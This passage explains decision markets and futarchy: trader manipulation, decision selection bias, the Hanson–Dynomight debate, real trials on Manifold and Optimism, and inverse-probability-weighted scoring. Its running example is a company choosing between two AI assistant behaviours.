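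In a second experiment the researchers paired participants, so that each market had two traders and a clock. They compared only the random choice and the max rule, and found no sign of manipulation. A second trader makes talking down an option risky, as the calculation for A and B showed. But this experiment was much smaller, with 283 pairs of markets in which lying would have been profitable, compared with 1,548 in the first. The estimated effect of the max rule on pricing errors was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, which is compatible with an effect as large as the 6 points in the first experiment. The result therefore doesn't show that a second trader eliminates manipulation.

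Two doctoral theses address a slightly different question, how well decision markets combine information scattered among traders. Forsell (2016), in *Experimental testing of old and new hypotheses in economics*, found that laboratory decision markets predicted less accurately than ordinary prediction markets, probably because they were more complicated, and that the payment and decision rules made little difference. According to ElKashef (2023), in *An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets*, Forsell's participants forecast a continuous quantity by trading five contracts, each for a different range of values.

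ElKashef ran a simpler experiment in which each urn contained ten balls, eight of one colour and two of the other, and each participant saw one ball before trading for one minute. These decision markets did combine private information, and how well they did so depended partly on whether the decision rule gave traders an incentive to be honest. This conflicts with Forsell's result on decision rules. A likely explanation is that participants respond to incentives only when the task is simple enough for them to notice them.

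Participants in these studies had little money at stake and little time to practise. Teschner and colleagues paid about $2.50 on average for a session of around 15 minutes. They accept that larger rewards or longer experience might change behaviour, and that an open market is more likely to attract somebody who understands both the subject and the trading rules. One such person may be enough, because a single trader can move the final price.

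They also describe a real exchange that gave its traders a similar incentive. The American Civics Exchange, which ran markets on political outcomes, awarded cash prizes based on prices at a monthly deadline. In its first month, traders manipulated prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond, and the exchange switched to an unannounced closing time. If the company did the same, a forecaster who falsely lowered the forecast for A would risk having someone correct it before the market closed. An unannounced close would do less to stop her from falsely raising the forecast for B, which she can do well before the close, because an informed trader who only lowers it again earns nothing.

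## When being chosen is itself evidence of endorsement

When the company may know something the forecasters don't, it can end up with the worse assistant even if every forecaster tells the truth.

### A trial that only the company can see

Now suppose the two assistants have different numbers. Everyone knows that A, which asks before acting, has a 0.60 chance of a yes verdict. B, which acts and reports afterwards, is less familiar. Users will either like it, giving it a 0.90 chance, or find it intrusive, giving it a 0.20 chance. The two outcomes are equally likely, so B's chance averages 0.55, and a company that knows nothing more should choose A.

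However, the company is also running a private trial that will show how users respond to B, and the trial has an even chance of finishing before the decision. If it finishes in time, the company acts on the result and takes B only if users liked it. If it doesn't, the company takes the option with the higher forecast. Forecasters know about the trial, but not whether it has finished or how users responded.

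A forecaster in B's market has to state the probability of a yes if the company chooses B. Suppose she expects B to have the higher forecast.

| What happens | Probability | Company's choice | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial finishes, users like B | 0.25 | B | 0.90 |
| Trial finishes, users dislike B | 0.25 | A | 0.60 |
| Trial doesn't finish | 0.50 | B | 0.55 |

The company chooses B with probability 0.75. The probability that it chooses B and then gets a yes is 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.50. Her honest forecast for B is therefore 0.50 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.67. The forecast for A stays at 0.60, since choosing A reveals nothing about A. Because B's forecast is higher, a company without a trial result chooses B, which lowers its chance of a yes by five percentage points.

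The 0.67 is a conditional forecast, P(yes | B), in which the company's choice of B counts as evidence. The company needed the causal forecast for imposing B, P(yes | do(B)), which is 0.55. The two differ here because bets on B are void whenever the trial has gone badly, so an honest forecaster can ignore those cases.

Checking past forecasts against verdicts won't reveal this problem either. Over many decisions like this one, two thirds of the adopted B's would get a yes, as forecast. To see it, the company would have to keep separate records for options it adopted after a favourable trial (90% yes) and those it adopted on the forecasts alone (55%).

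B's forecast exceeds A's whenever the trial has more than a one-in-four chance of finishing in time. With a smaller chance, the forecasts can't settle with either option ahead. If A were ahead, the company would choose B only after a favourable trial, so B's forecast should be 0.90. But that would put B ahead, and its forecast should then be less than 0.60. Honest forecasters would probably leave the two almost level, which would be little help in choosing between them.

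The company still has a reason to keep the trial. Even with the misleading forecast, its overall chance of a yes is 0.65 with the trial, compared with 0.60 if it chose A without one. But it could have had 0.675 by choosing A whenever the trial didn't finish.

The bias helps whichever option people know less about. Everyone knows A's chance, whereas B's forecast rises because the company might use hidden information to screen out the bad case. People will usually understand a new AI behaviour less well than the current default, so the bias will tend to favour the new one. Someone who wanted the company to adopt a behaviour could exploit this by proposing one whose reception is hard to predict.

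### Why endorsement is especially exposed

When a board decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, its private information is mostly about the business, and a forecast of the share price has to allow for what that information might be. A company choosing an AI behaviour has private information more closely related to the outcome being forecast, which is whether a panel will endorse the behaviour. The company reads complaints, surveys its users, asks large customers what they would tolerate, and tends to adopt a behaviour where opinion already favours it. The panel's verdict will depend partly on the same opinion, so adoption will often be evidence that the panel will endorse the behaviour, even if the behaviour itself wins no one over.

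The choice may also reveal how keen the company's managers are on B. Managers who chose B because they believed in it will probably fix its mistakes faster than managers who had B forced on them by a regulator. A forecaster who learns that the company chose B should therefore expect keener managers and a better verdict on B.

The conditional forecast can also be too low. This happens if the company would adopt B only to save money during a bad year, because adoption then suggests that users are about to see other cuts.

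The link between adoption and approval can be a real effect rather than a bias. If the panel comes to like whatever the company adopts, as people did with their own choices in the experiments that Kanwal and Tran cite, adoption raises the chance of a yes, and a causal forecast should include that effect. The causal part of the link is whatever would remain if the company had picked B by tossing a coin.

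### How the dispute developed

Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy. Voters or their representatives define success, and markets determine which policies would achieve it. He listed the problem, as "decision selection bias", among the difficulties in *Conditional Markets*, a talk from June 2002, and discussed it again in two papers published in 2006.

A blogger writing as Anders_H gave a worked example in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015). Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush are competing for the presidency, and voters want to know which of them would make a North Korean nuclear attack less likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world:

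- In four of them Kim Jong-un stays in power. Clinton wins two of these and Bush wins two, and each faces an attack in one.
- In the other three a rebellion removes Kim. Clinton wins one, Bush wins two, and there is no attack.

Changing the winner would not change whether an attack happens in any state, so the causal chance is 2/7 for either candidate. But an attack occurs in one of the three states that Clinton wins and one of the four that Bush wins, so the conditional forecasts are 1/3 and 1/4. Clinton's forecast is higher because her victory is a sign that Kim is still in power, and voters who followed the market would elect Bush.

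Some readers asked how this could happen if everyone knew about Kim before the vote. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when something happens after people trade but before somebody decides, and it affects both the decision and the outcome.

Anders_H considered two solutions. The government could commit absolutely to choosing by the closing prices, or forecasters could bet separately on what happens if Kim stays and if he falls, and the government could combine the answers. Combining them gives the correct probability for either candidate, 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7. But every further factor multiplies the number of markets, and people may disagree about which factors matter. For endorsement, the main factor is existing opinion, which would be hard to reduce to a short list of conditions.

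Others approached the same problem through decision theory. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026), a later and broader criticism, credits Caspar Oesterheld with noticing in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory. That theory rates an act by how good the news would be that one had done it, whereas causal decision theory rates it by what it would cause.

The blogger Dynomight took up the argument in 2022, comparing market prices to correlations in observational data, and returned to it in June 2025, calling the problem a "fundamental flaw". The second attempt set off a wider dispute, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the newsletter of the play-money prediction site Manifold.

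Dynomight's main example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it's always heads. When trading ends, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and bets on the other coin are void. A is the slightly better choice. But if traders may learn which way B lands before trading ends, a bet on B is hard to lose. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will win. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the bettor will get her money back. Traders should therefore pay more for B, even though they consider A the better coin.

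Dynomight also claimed that no change to the payouts could fix this. The proof works like the earlier one about deterministic decision rules. If bets on B count only after good news, two forecasters who disagree only about B's chance after bad news will expect the same payment as each other for any given report. So no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report her own overall chance for B.

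The proof is sound, but it concerns only the accuracy of a single forecast, not whether the best option has the highest forecast. It also assumes the forecaster believes that relevant news may arrive and void her bet. If she is certain that no more news will come out, she has no bad-news case to ignore.

### Testing the coin example

A Manifold user, Bolton Bailey, turned the two coins into a real market and promised to reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders pushed B to about 90% before the reveal. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

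This is good evidence that people trade as the theory predicts when everyone knows that decisive news is coming. But it is only one play-money market, built to show the effect, so we can't learn from it how often the effect would matter. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* argues that the design is as contrived as a gerrymandered electoral map. Traders knew the exact odds, one coin's secret was certain to be revealed before the market closed, and the market's prices decided which coin to flip.

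For an AI company, the first condition matters least, since traders can overprice B without knowing the exact odds. A trial report could easily satisfy the second. A company would want the third, because if the choice is based only on the prices, hidden information can't affect it at the end.

### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the coin prices are badly biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. But he attributes the bias to a particular sequence in which traders set the price, then information comes out, then someone uses it to make the decision. He argues that avoiding this sequence removes the bias.

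His model of Bailey's market includes some chance that the wrong coin ends up ahead even after the reveal. If that chance is the same whether B turns out good or bad, a price of 0.90 would be consistent with traders estimating it at about one in seven.

The bias in Bailey's market disappeared before the scheduled coin flip because the reveal came first. Dynomight therefore proposed a version with no fixed closing time. Each day someone draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the market, a 2 reveals the truth about B, and any other number changes nothing, so the close and the reveal are equally likely to come first.

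If B is ahead before the reveal, someone will flip it in every case where the close comes first (probability 0.50) and in 59% of the others (0.295), for a total probability of 0.795. The probability that B is flipped and lands heads is 0.59, so B should trade at 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 0.74, until one of the two numbers comes up. If a 1 comes first, the market closes at that biased price and the worse coin wins.

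An unannounced closing time makes last-minute manipulation harder, but it also leaves forecasters unsure whether more news will arrive before the choice. A company that might receive relevant news has to weigh the risk of manipulation against this uncertainty.

Hanson recommends announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If the right time is uncertain, he would run a market at each possible decision point and add waiting as an option. In the assistants' case, waiting for the trial result is worth 0.75, because it gives an even chance of choosing B at 0.90 or falling back on A at 0.60. The market should therefore favor waiting, as long as delay does little harm. The extra option deals with news that hasn't arrived yet, but not with news the company already has and keeps to itself.

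Under the max rule, letting insiders trade may not correct a wrong price. Suppose an employee knows that the trial hasn't finished and sees B priced at 0.67. If she lowers B to its true value of 0.55, the company takes A and her bet is void. If she stops just above 0.60, the company takes B and she expects to gain about 0.011 under the quadratic score, so if she trades for profit, she will leave the worse option in front. It seems better for the company to publish what it knows, including that it has no result yet. Honest forecasters would then lower B to 0.55.

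Hanson's fuller account, *Decision Selection Bias*, adds that organisations should measure prices over a short, known period and pay extra for information just before it, so that late news comes out in time to affect those prices. It also recommends making some choices at random.

The same post argues that the bias rarely reverses the advice. Its example of a reversal is an oval on a chart whose axes show a firm's share price if the board dismisses the CEO and if it keeps her. Speculators know only that the true pair of prices lies somewhere in the oval, while the board knows the exact point and picks the option with the higher price. Averaging over the whole oval favours dismissal. But speculators betting on dismissal average only over the part where the board would dismiss her, and those betting on keeping her average only over the rest. Comparing these two averages favours keeping her.

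Hanson designed this as a worst case, and the advice seldom flipped when he varied the correlation between the two values. This is less reassuring when one option is familiar and the other is new, as with A and B, because hidden information may inflate only one of the forecasts.

### The argument that there is no flaw

Some of Dynomight's readers went further than Hanson and denied that there was a flaw. Their best argument is about the trader whose bid puts coin B in the lead. She can't treat B's lead as a sign that someone else has learned something good, because she created it herself. If prices alone determine the choice and no more news can arrive, she should pay only what B is worth when flipped, which is 0.59.

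That seems right for the coins when everyone knows the closing time, but it fails when the decision-maker has private information. A forecaster who moves B past A knows she is causing an uninformed company to adopt B. She should still state 0.67, because the company will void her bet if it has seen a bad result. So a forecaster who understands cause and effect perfectly can still give the company the wrong number.

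Another reply was that organisations sometimes depart from market prices anyway, so traders see some cases where the choice reveals nothing about the outcome. This works only if the departures are unrelated to the outcome. A company that overrides a forecast usually has a reason, and when the forecast is about endorsement, the reason will often be that the company expects complaints.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which of these situations is typical:

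| What anyone learns between the bet and the choice | Early forecasts | Forecasts at the close |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything, and forecasts alone determine the choice | Causal | Causal |
| Everyone learns the news before a known closing time, and forecasts alone determine the choice | Can mislead | Causal |
| Everyone may learn the news, but the closing time is random | Can mislead | Can mislead |
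| The decision-maker may learn the news and forecasters don't | Can mislead | Can mislead |

Dynomight's argument requires some chance that news will affect the choice after people have bet. Hanson's requires an organisation that can put everything it knows into the prices, announce the moment of decision and then follow the prices. The readers who saw no flaw must assume that information reaches the choice only through the prices.

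Hanson's conditions are achievable for some decisions, but hard for an AI company to meet. It would have to give up its veto, or at least promise not to base a veto on anything forecasters don't know. Much of what its managers know about public opinion may also be impressions they couldn't write down. The last row of the table seems the most realistic starting point for endorsement forecasts.

### Markets that made real choices

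Manifold users also tried futarchy in a rock-paper-scissors match. In each round a user called Tumbles locked in a move, and traders bet on whether Manifold would win the best-of-seven match if it played rock, paper or scissors. The option with the highest price at a fixed time became Manifold's move, and bets on the other two were void. Tumbles could bet too, but not in the last 12 hours of a round. Manifold won 4–3.

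That is almost no evidence, since random play would also win such a match half the time. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* also doubts that it was a meaningful test. The match couldn't show the hidden-information bias either, because only the prices determined Manifold's moves.

*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on the results of randomised experiments that the author planned to run on himself. He ran two, on the Pomodoro method of timed work and on vitamin D₃, and their markets got logarithmic scores of −0.326 and −0.333. Because each experiment assigned the treatment at random, forecasters were predicting a causal effect. But two results are weak evidence, and the author calls his own statistics very bad practice.

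MetaDAO, a platform for organisations that run on a blockchain, uses decision markets with real money. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* describes a hypothetical proposal to cut an organisation's payments to users by 70%. Traders bet in one market conditional on the proposal passing and in another conditional on its failing. For the proposal to pass, the price in the first market must be 3% higher than in the second. This margin protects only against small biases. In the assistants' case, B is about 11% ahead of A and would pass easily. MetaDAO shows that an organisation can run on such markets, but it doesn't show whether the proposals it rejected would have done worse.

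The most informative trial so far is probably one by Optimism, a blockchain network whose members vote on grants. Between March and June 2025, a decision market and Optimism's usual Grants Council each picked five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 OP, the network's token. Forecasters used play money to bet on how much each project's total value locked (TVL), the value of the assets its users had deposited, would rise over 84 days if it received a grant. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports 430 forecasters and 5,898 trades, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

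The market and the council both chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm. The market's five projects together grew by about $32.5 million more than the council's initial top five. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two best performers but also the worst. Optimism concludes that the market did at least as well as the council, but warns that only three projects on each side differed.

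The forecasts were poor. They totaled about $239 million of growth for the five winners, roughly $200 million too much. Rocket Pool had the highest forecast, $59 million, apparently because people misunderstood what the measure counted, and it stayed at zero. Optimism suggests several causes for the overall overestimate, including play money, a misleading starting point and attempts to influence the grants. The incentives were lopsided. According to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards*, the most accurate forecaster received 3,000 OP, while a project that got into the top five received 100,000.

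The council was also a weak standard of comparison. *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* includes feedback criticising the experiment because the council had to rank projects without knowing how the project teams planned to use the money. Optimism's organisers replied that the council had been free to run its normal application process. Another participant suggested comparing the market with random selection.

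The five highest forecasts determined the market's grants, so none of this bears directly on hidden information. But Optimism's follow-up, the *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, shows how easily an organisation can mistake selection for an effect of the grant. It compared projects just above and just below the cutoff, assuming they were otherwise similar. The fifth and sixth projects had almost identical forecasts of $41.2 million. Receiving a grant at first seemed to raise TVL, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysts accounted for each project's earlier growth.

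The winners may already have been growing, since the question was how much a project would grow with a grant, not how much *more* it would grow than without one. A company choosing between A and B for the same users can directly compare the chances that they would endorse each. If it were choosing which country should get B first, it would have the same problem as Optimism, because a country whose users approve of everything would look like the best choice.

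Another weakness of the comparison is that, according to Optimism's own rankings, the council also gave 100,000 OP to the sixth-placed project, Silo, and to three of the next four. Most of the projects just below the cutoff therefore received grants too, which makes it hard to conclude that the grants did nothing. The overlap was still useful for checking forecasts, because forecasters had predicted what those four projects would do with a grant, and they received one even though the market had passed them over.

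## Scoring forecasts when the choice is randomised

Both problems arise because the company's choice determines which bets count. A dishonest forecaster can steer the choice towards the bet she wants counted, and an honest one can ignore every case in which the company would reject the option. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that a company can remove the incentive to lie by leaving the choice partly to chance and adjusting the payments to match. A random draw can also remove the bias caused by hidden information, if the company uses what it knows carefully.

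### Dividing by the chance of being chosen

The procedure has four steps:

1. The company promises to use a decision rule with full support, meaning that every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts turn out to be.
2. Forecasters trade as before. When the market closes, the rule turns the final forecasts into a probability for each option.
3. The company draws one option at random, using those probabilities, and adopts it.
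4. After the verdict, the company pays each forecaster who changed that option's forecast the usual change in score, divided by *d*, the probability that the option had in the draw. Bets on the other options are void.

Statisticians call the division inverse-probability weighting. Suppose the rule chooses the option with the higher forecast with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. Gains and losses are then 20 times their usual size when the less likely option is chosen, but only about 5% larger than usual when the more likely one is.

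To see why this works, suppose a forecaster expects her changes to improve the score by *g*(A) if the panel judges A and by *g*(B) if it judges B. Her expected payment is

*d*(A) × *g*(A)/*d*(A) + *d*(B) × *g*(B)/*d*(B) = *g*(A) + *g*(B).

The probabilities cancel, so she expects exactly what she would earn if the company could adopt both options and the panel judged both. She therefore cannot gain by making either option more likely. Since the quadratic score is strictly proper in each market separately, she does best by stating her true probability in both.

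Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will neglect the less likely ones. They have no reason to neglect any question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives correspondingly more weight to those it is less likely to mark.

Randomising without the division doesn't work. In the original example, the forecaster can again correct B's forecast from 0.20 to its true value of 0.75, overstate it, or correct B's and understate A's.

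| What the forecaster does | Chance that the company draws B | Expected gain without division | Expected gain with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises B to 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.3025 |
| Raises B to just above 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.3000 |
| Raises B to 0.75 and lowers A to just below 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.287 | 0.3000 |

Without division, exaggerating B earns a forecaster about 19 times as much as telling the truth, because it makes the company about 19 times as likely to draw B. The company would have to draw the lower-priced option 49.8% of the time before honesty became the better choice, and it would then hardly be using the forecasts. This may help explain why the randomised rules that Teschner and colleagues tested, which had no such division, didn't reduce lying.

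With division, each lie lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.0025. This penalty is small, but it is the same as she would face in two ordinary prediction markets. A second forecaster who finds B at 0.80 can also expect to gain 0.0025 by lowering it to 0.75, whereas under the max rule she would gain nothing.

### Why every option needs a chance

The company might prefer to keep some options out of the draw, such as any with a forecast below 0.30. Chen and colleagues prove that this would lose the guarantee, for the same reason that ruled out deterministic rules. If the final forecasts leave B with no chance of being chosen, two forecasters who disagree only about B expect the same payment from any given statement, so telling the truth can't be the uniquely best choice for both.

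Chen and colleagues also characterise all the payment rules that work. Under each rule, the amount an honest forecaster expects to earn is a strictly convex function of her beliefs, which means that its graph curves upwards everywhere, as 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) does for the quadratic score. Her expected payment for any forecast lies on the straight line (or flat surface, with several options) that touches the graph at that forecast. The line lies below the graph everywhere else, so she expects to earn less if she states anything but her true belief.

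In every such rule, one part of the payment depends only on what she stated, and another depends on the verdict. The company must divide the second part by *d*, but it can pay the first part in full whichever option it draws. This gives it some freedom in how it spreads the risk, but it can't avoid the large multiplier on unlikely options.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight proves that no payout rule works, but the proof assumes that the market cancels all bets on an option whose price ends below some threshold. A rule with full support never does that. Dynomight accepts that randomised designs can recover causal estimates, but argues that people underestimate their drawbacks.

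Chen and colleagues point out that the company can wait for the final forecasts and then choose any probabilities above zero, because *d* cancels whatever its value. Forecasters only need to trust that every option will have some chance of being chosen and that the company will divide by the probability it actually used.

The guarantee still covers each forecast only in isolation, as in an ordinary prediction market. Chen and colleagues note that existing results on ordinary markets also apply here if what forecasters know about one option tells them nothing about the others. Under certain conditions, prices then come to reflect everyone's private information even when forecasters plan several moves ahead. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where the same information bears on several options. That is probably the assistants' situation, since learning that users hate interruptions tells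 them something about both A and B.

### Why a random draw carries no news

In the earlier example, B's average chance of a yes was 0.55 (0.90 if users liked it and 0.20 if they didn't), compared with 0.60 for A. But a private trial with an even chance of finishing in time raised the honest forecast for B to about 0.67, because a bad result voided the bets on B.

Now suppose the company draws B with probability 0.95 after a good result and 0.05 after a bad one. If there's no result, it gives 0.95 to the higher forecast. It divides each payment by the probability it used. After a bad result, a bet on B counts only one time in 20, but it then counts 20 times as much. A forecaster therefore can't ignore the bad case. All three cases affect her expected payment in proportion to how likely they are, and her best forecast is

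0.25 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.55.

This is the causal forecast the company wanted. A now has the higher forecast, as it should, and the company's overall chance of a yes is 0.665. The chance was 0.65 with the misleading forecast, and would be 0.675 if the company could get the correct forecasts without randomising. Correcting the forecast therefore raises the chance by 2.5 percentage points, and the random draws lower it by one.

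The same reasoning fixes the problem in Dynomight's two-coin example. With a weighted draw, buyers of the trick coin could no longer count on a refund if it turned out to be the bad kind. They would sometimes lose 20 times their stake instead, and the coin would be worth only 0.59.

The company can use its private information to set the probabilities, but not to override the draw. If it adopted B after a good trial and A after a bad one, and drew at random only when it had no result, the honest forecast would go back to about 0.67. The same would happen if managers followed the draw except when they had a bad feeling about the winner. The company therefore has to write down honest probabilities before the draw, and somebody outside the company should probably check them.

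### Counting only the random choices

Another approach separates the random choices from the deliberate ones. *Decision Selection Bias* quotes a version that Hanson published in 2006. The decision-maker commits to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders bet on what would happen if both dice showed a one and the coin then picked a given option. Otherwise, the decision-maker can choose however it likes.

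Suppose the company flips a coin between A and B in 10% of cases and adopts the option with the higher forecast in the rest. It would still adopt the option with the lower forecast 5% of the time, but bets would count only after a coin flip, so every bet would have the same 5% chance of counting. The company could multiply all payments by 20 to make up for this. The forecaster who corrects B honestly would expect 0.3025, and the one who exaggerates would expect 0.3000, the same as with division.

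The averages match because this scheme is the weighted draw with an extra lottery. When A leads, the company adopts it in 95% of cases, and five of those 95 percentage points come from the coin. Paying only when the coin picks A, at 20 times the usual payment, gives the same average as paying whenever A is adopted, at 1/0.95 times the usual payment.

The extra lottery makes forecasts about the favourite much riskier. Suppose B's true chance is 0.90. A forecaster who raised B's forecast from 0.20 to 0.90 would make B the favourite. Under the weighted draw, she would be scored 95% of the time, gaining 0.66 on a yes and losing 0.81 on a no. If only coin flips counted, she would be scored 5% of the time, gaining 12.60 or losing 15.40. The company would also leave most of its verdicts out of the scoring.

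On the other hand, this version requires much less of the company. In the 90% of cases where bets don't count, its managers can use private trials, impressions they couldn't put into words, or a veto, without having to state probabilities, because none of this affects the coin. For an AI company whose managers won't bind themselves to the forecasts, this freedom may be worth the larger swings in payment.

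Hanson thinks random decisions would be very effective but expensive, so in the same post he suggests a cheaper alternative, in which an organisation would follow its markets but randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. He reasons that failing to make a good change usually does less harm than making one the organisation had decided against. He says this should give good estimates of what happens without a change, although the estimates for adopting one could still be biased.

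One of his readers asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection for this to work, and the trial example suggests that they would. In that example, the company chooses B in 75% of cases and A in 25%. Randomly rejecting one in 20 of the B choices adds 3.75 percentage points to A's 25%, so random choices make up only about 13% of the cases in which bets on A count. The forecast for A was already right in this example, and the random rejection leaves the misleading forecast for B at 0.67. A proposed change that loses in the market would still have no chance of being adopted, so forecasters could still profit from steering the choice.

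### What forecasters risk

The forecaster who honestly raises B to 0.75 expects to gain 0.3025 whatever *d* is, but the possible payments become more extreme as *d* falls. With *d* = 0.05:

| What happens | Probability | Her payment |
|---|---|---|
| The company draws A | 0.95 | 0 |
| The company draws B and the panel says yes | 0.0375 | +11.55 |
| The company draws B and the panel says no | 0.0125 | −10.45 |

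The standard deviation of her payment is about 2.5, eight times the average. In an ordinary market where the panel always judged B, it would be about 0.48. She might also have to pay 10.45, so the company would need a deposit of that size from anyone making this correction.

The proofs assume that forecasters are risk-neutral, which matters more here than in an ordinary market. If the forecaster raises B to just above 0.80, B becomes the favourite, and she would gain or lose at most about 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.54. She would give up 0.0025 on average and avoid most of the risk. Even a slightly risk-averse forecaster would do this, and the company would then adopt the worse option 95% of the time.

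Suppose each doubling of her wealth is worth the same to her (economists call this logarithmic utility). She would prefer exaggerating to telling the truth unless her wealth were more than about 1,200 times the scoring unit, which is the amount an ordinary market would pay for a perfect forecast. With a unit of $100, the threshold is $120,000. The company can reduce the temptation to exaggerate by using small stakes or by recruiting firms that make many such forecasts, but small stakes also give people less reason to gather information.

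Scoring forecasts only when a coin flip made the choice removes this temptation, because the forecaster can't change the chance that her bet will count. She would still be too cautious. With the same attitude to risk and wealth of 50 units, she would raise B only to about 0.67 instead of 0.75. Errors like this keep forecasts too close to the market's opening forecast, which puts a new behaviour at a disadvantage if it opens too low.

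### What the company risks

The company's expected payment doesn't depend on *d* either. It expects to pay 0.3025 for the correction to B, but it needs 11.55 available in case it draws B and the panel says yes. Chen and colleagues show that if a rule allows an option's probability to get arbitrarily close to zero, the amount the company might have to pay has no limit.

Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a budget *b*. For each option, the company finds the largest unweighted amount that the forecasters together could be owed under either verdict, and divides it by *b* to get the lowest probability it can afford to give that option. It then gives whatever probability is left over to the option it prefers. They call this rule approx-max.

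The largest amount owed for B is 0.5775, after a yes, so the company must draw B with probability at least 0.5775/*b*. That is about 0.29 with a budget of 2 units and 0.058 with a budget of 10. The average loss is small because the company gives up only five percentage points of endorsement each time it draws B instead of A.

The loss can be much larger when forecasters find that an option is worse than its opening price implied. Suppose B had opened at 0.80 and they discovered that its true chance was 0.10. The largest amount owed would then be 0.63, after a no, and the company would have to adopt B slightly more often than in the original example, even though it now knew that B was a very poor option.

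| Budget, in scoring units | Lowest chance of drawing B if its forecast rose from 0.20 to 0.75 | Endorsement lost, in percentage points | Lowest chance of drawing B if its forecast fell from 0.80 to 0.10 | Endorsement lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.29 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.3 | 0.063 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 0.0058 | 0.03 | 0.0063 | 0.4 |

The formula also needs a minimum probability for every option. Without one, if somebody moves B's forecast away from its opening value and somebody else moves it back, the forecasters together are owed nothing, so the formula gives B a probability of zero. The person who corrected the error is then not paid.

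Most of a larger budget is money held in reserve. If a unit is $1,000, a budget of 10 ties up $10,000, although the average payment for the correction to B is about $300. A company that ran a hundred similar markets would expect to pay about 30 units in total, with a standard deviation of about 25 if it drew the lower-priced option with 5% probability in each. A large AI developer could probably afford this. It could also shrink the scoring unit, but it would then pay less for information.

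In the original example the company gets little for its money, because it would have chosen A on the opening forecasts anyway. The method is worth paying for when the forecasts change the choice. If B's true chance of a yes were 0.90, an honest correction would make B the favourite, and the company's chance of a yes would rise from 0.80 to about 0.895, even with a 5% chance of drawing A. The company would pay at most 0.66 for that correction.

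The harder commitment may be going through with an unlucky draw. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manager who would sometimes have to hire the slower of two developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". The AI company would have two reasons to back out after drawing B. It would prefer A, and it would pay a forecaster who had corrected only B about 6 units on average if it took B, but nothing if it took A. If forecasters expect it to back out, they face the max rule again. The company could have the polling firm make the draw in public and hold the money, though some options are too dangerous to put in any draw.

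### Trading in shares

Most prediction market traders are used to buying shares and don't expect a bill afterwards. Chen and colleagues worried that a share version of their method would need variable payouts or large upfront costs. In *Securities Based Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2021) work out such a version and show that the payouts have to vary. A yes share in B pays 1/*d* if the company draws B and the panel says yes, and nothing otherwise, with no refund if the company draws A.

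A share in B that pays $20 with a probability of 0.05 × 0.75 is worth $0.75 on average, so its price can still serve as the forecast. With prices that match the quadratic score, raising B from 0.20 to 0.75 means buying 1.1 shares for $0.5225. The forecaster's expected profit is

0.05 × 0.75 × 1.1 × $20 − $0.5225 = $0.3025,

the same as before. The most she can lose has fallen from $10.45 to $0.5225, and she pays it upfront, so nobody has to chase her for a debt or hold a deposit.

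But she loses that amount 96.25% of the time and gains about $21.48 otherwise. The standard deviation of her profit rises from about 2.5 to 4.2. Wang and Pfeiffer's shares suit someone who needs to limit her worst loss or can't raise a deposit more than someone who dislikes variable income.

The company takes on the risk that the buyers no longer carry. It can't work out its largest possible loss in advance, because people can buy shares without changing the forecast. A person who buys one yes share and one no share in B pays $1 for the pair and receives $20 if the company draws B, whatever the panel says. Her expected profit is zero. But if she buys 1,000 pairs, the company has a one-in-20 chance of losing $19,000 and gains no information in return.

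Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take the other side of such lotteries, but acknowledge that the insurers would probably want a fee. A limit on each person's purchases would be simpler, if the company could stop people from opening several accounts. Wang and Pfeiffer also show that traders could carry all the liability if they sold shares to the company instead of buying them, but then the company would again have to make sure the traders could pay.

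They cite laboratory work on ordinary prediction markets which found that share trading and direct scoring performed about equally well, but they know of no such comparison for decision markets. People may find it odd that the payout on a share isn't fixed until trading ends, when the final forecasts determine *d*.

### The objection that randomising defeats the purpose

A 2026 critique calls futarchy parasitic on the organisations it governs. It argues that no payout structure can both reward causal knowledge and let the organisation act on that knowledge. It considers two ways to randomise and rejects both.

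Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The bull would do slightly more harm than good. But if traders believe that a market would approve it only in prosperous times, they will treat approval as a sign of prosperity. The forecast conditional on approval is then higher than the forecast conditional on rejection, so the market approves the bull. The misleading link between approval and prosperity comes from the traders' own expectations, so the organisation can't remove it by publishing what it knows.

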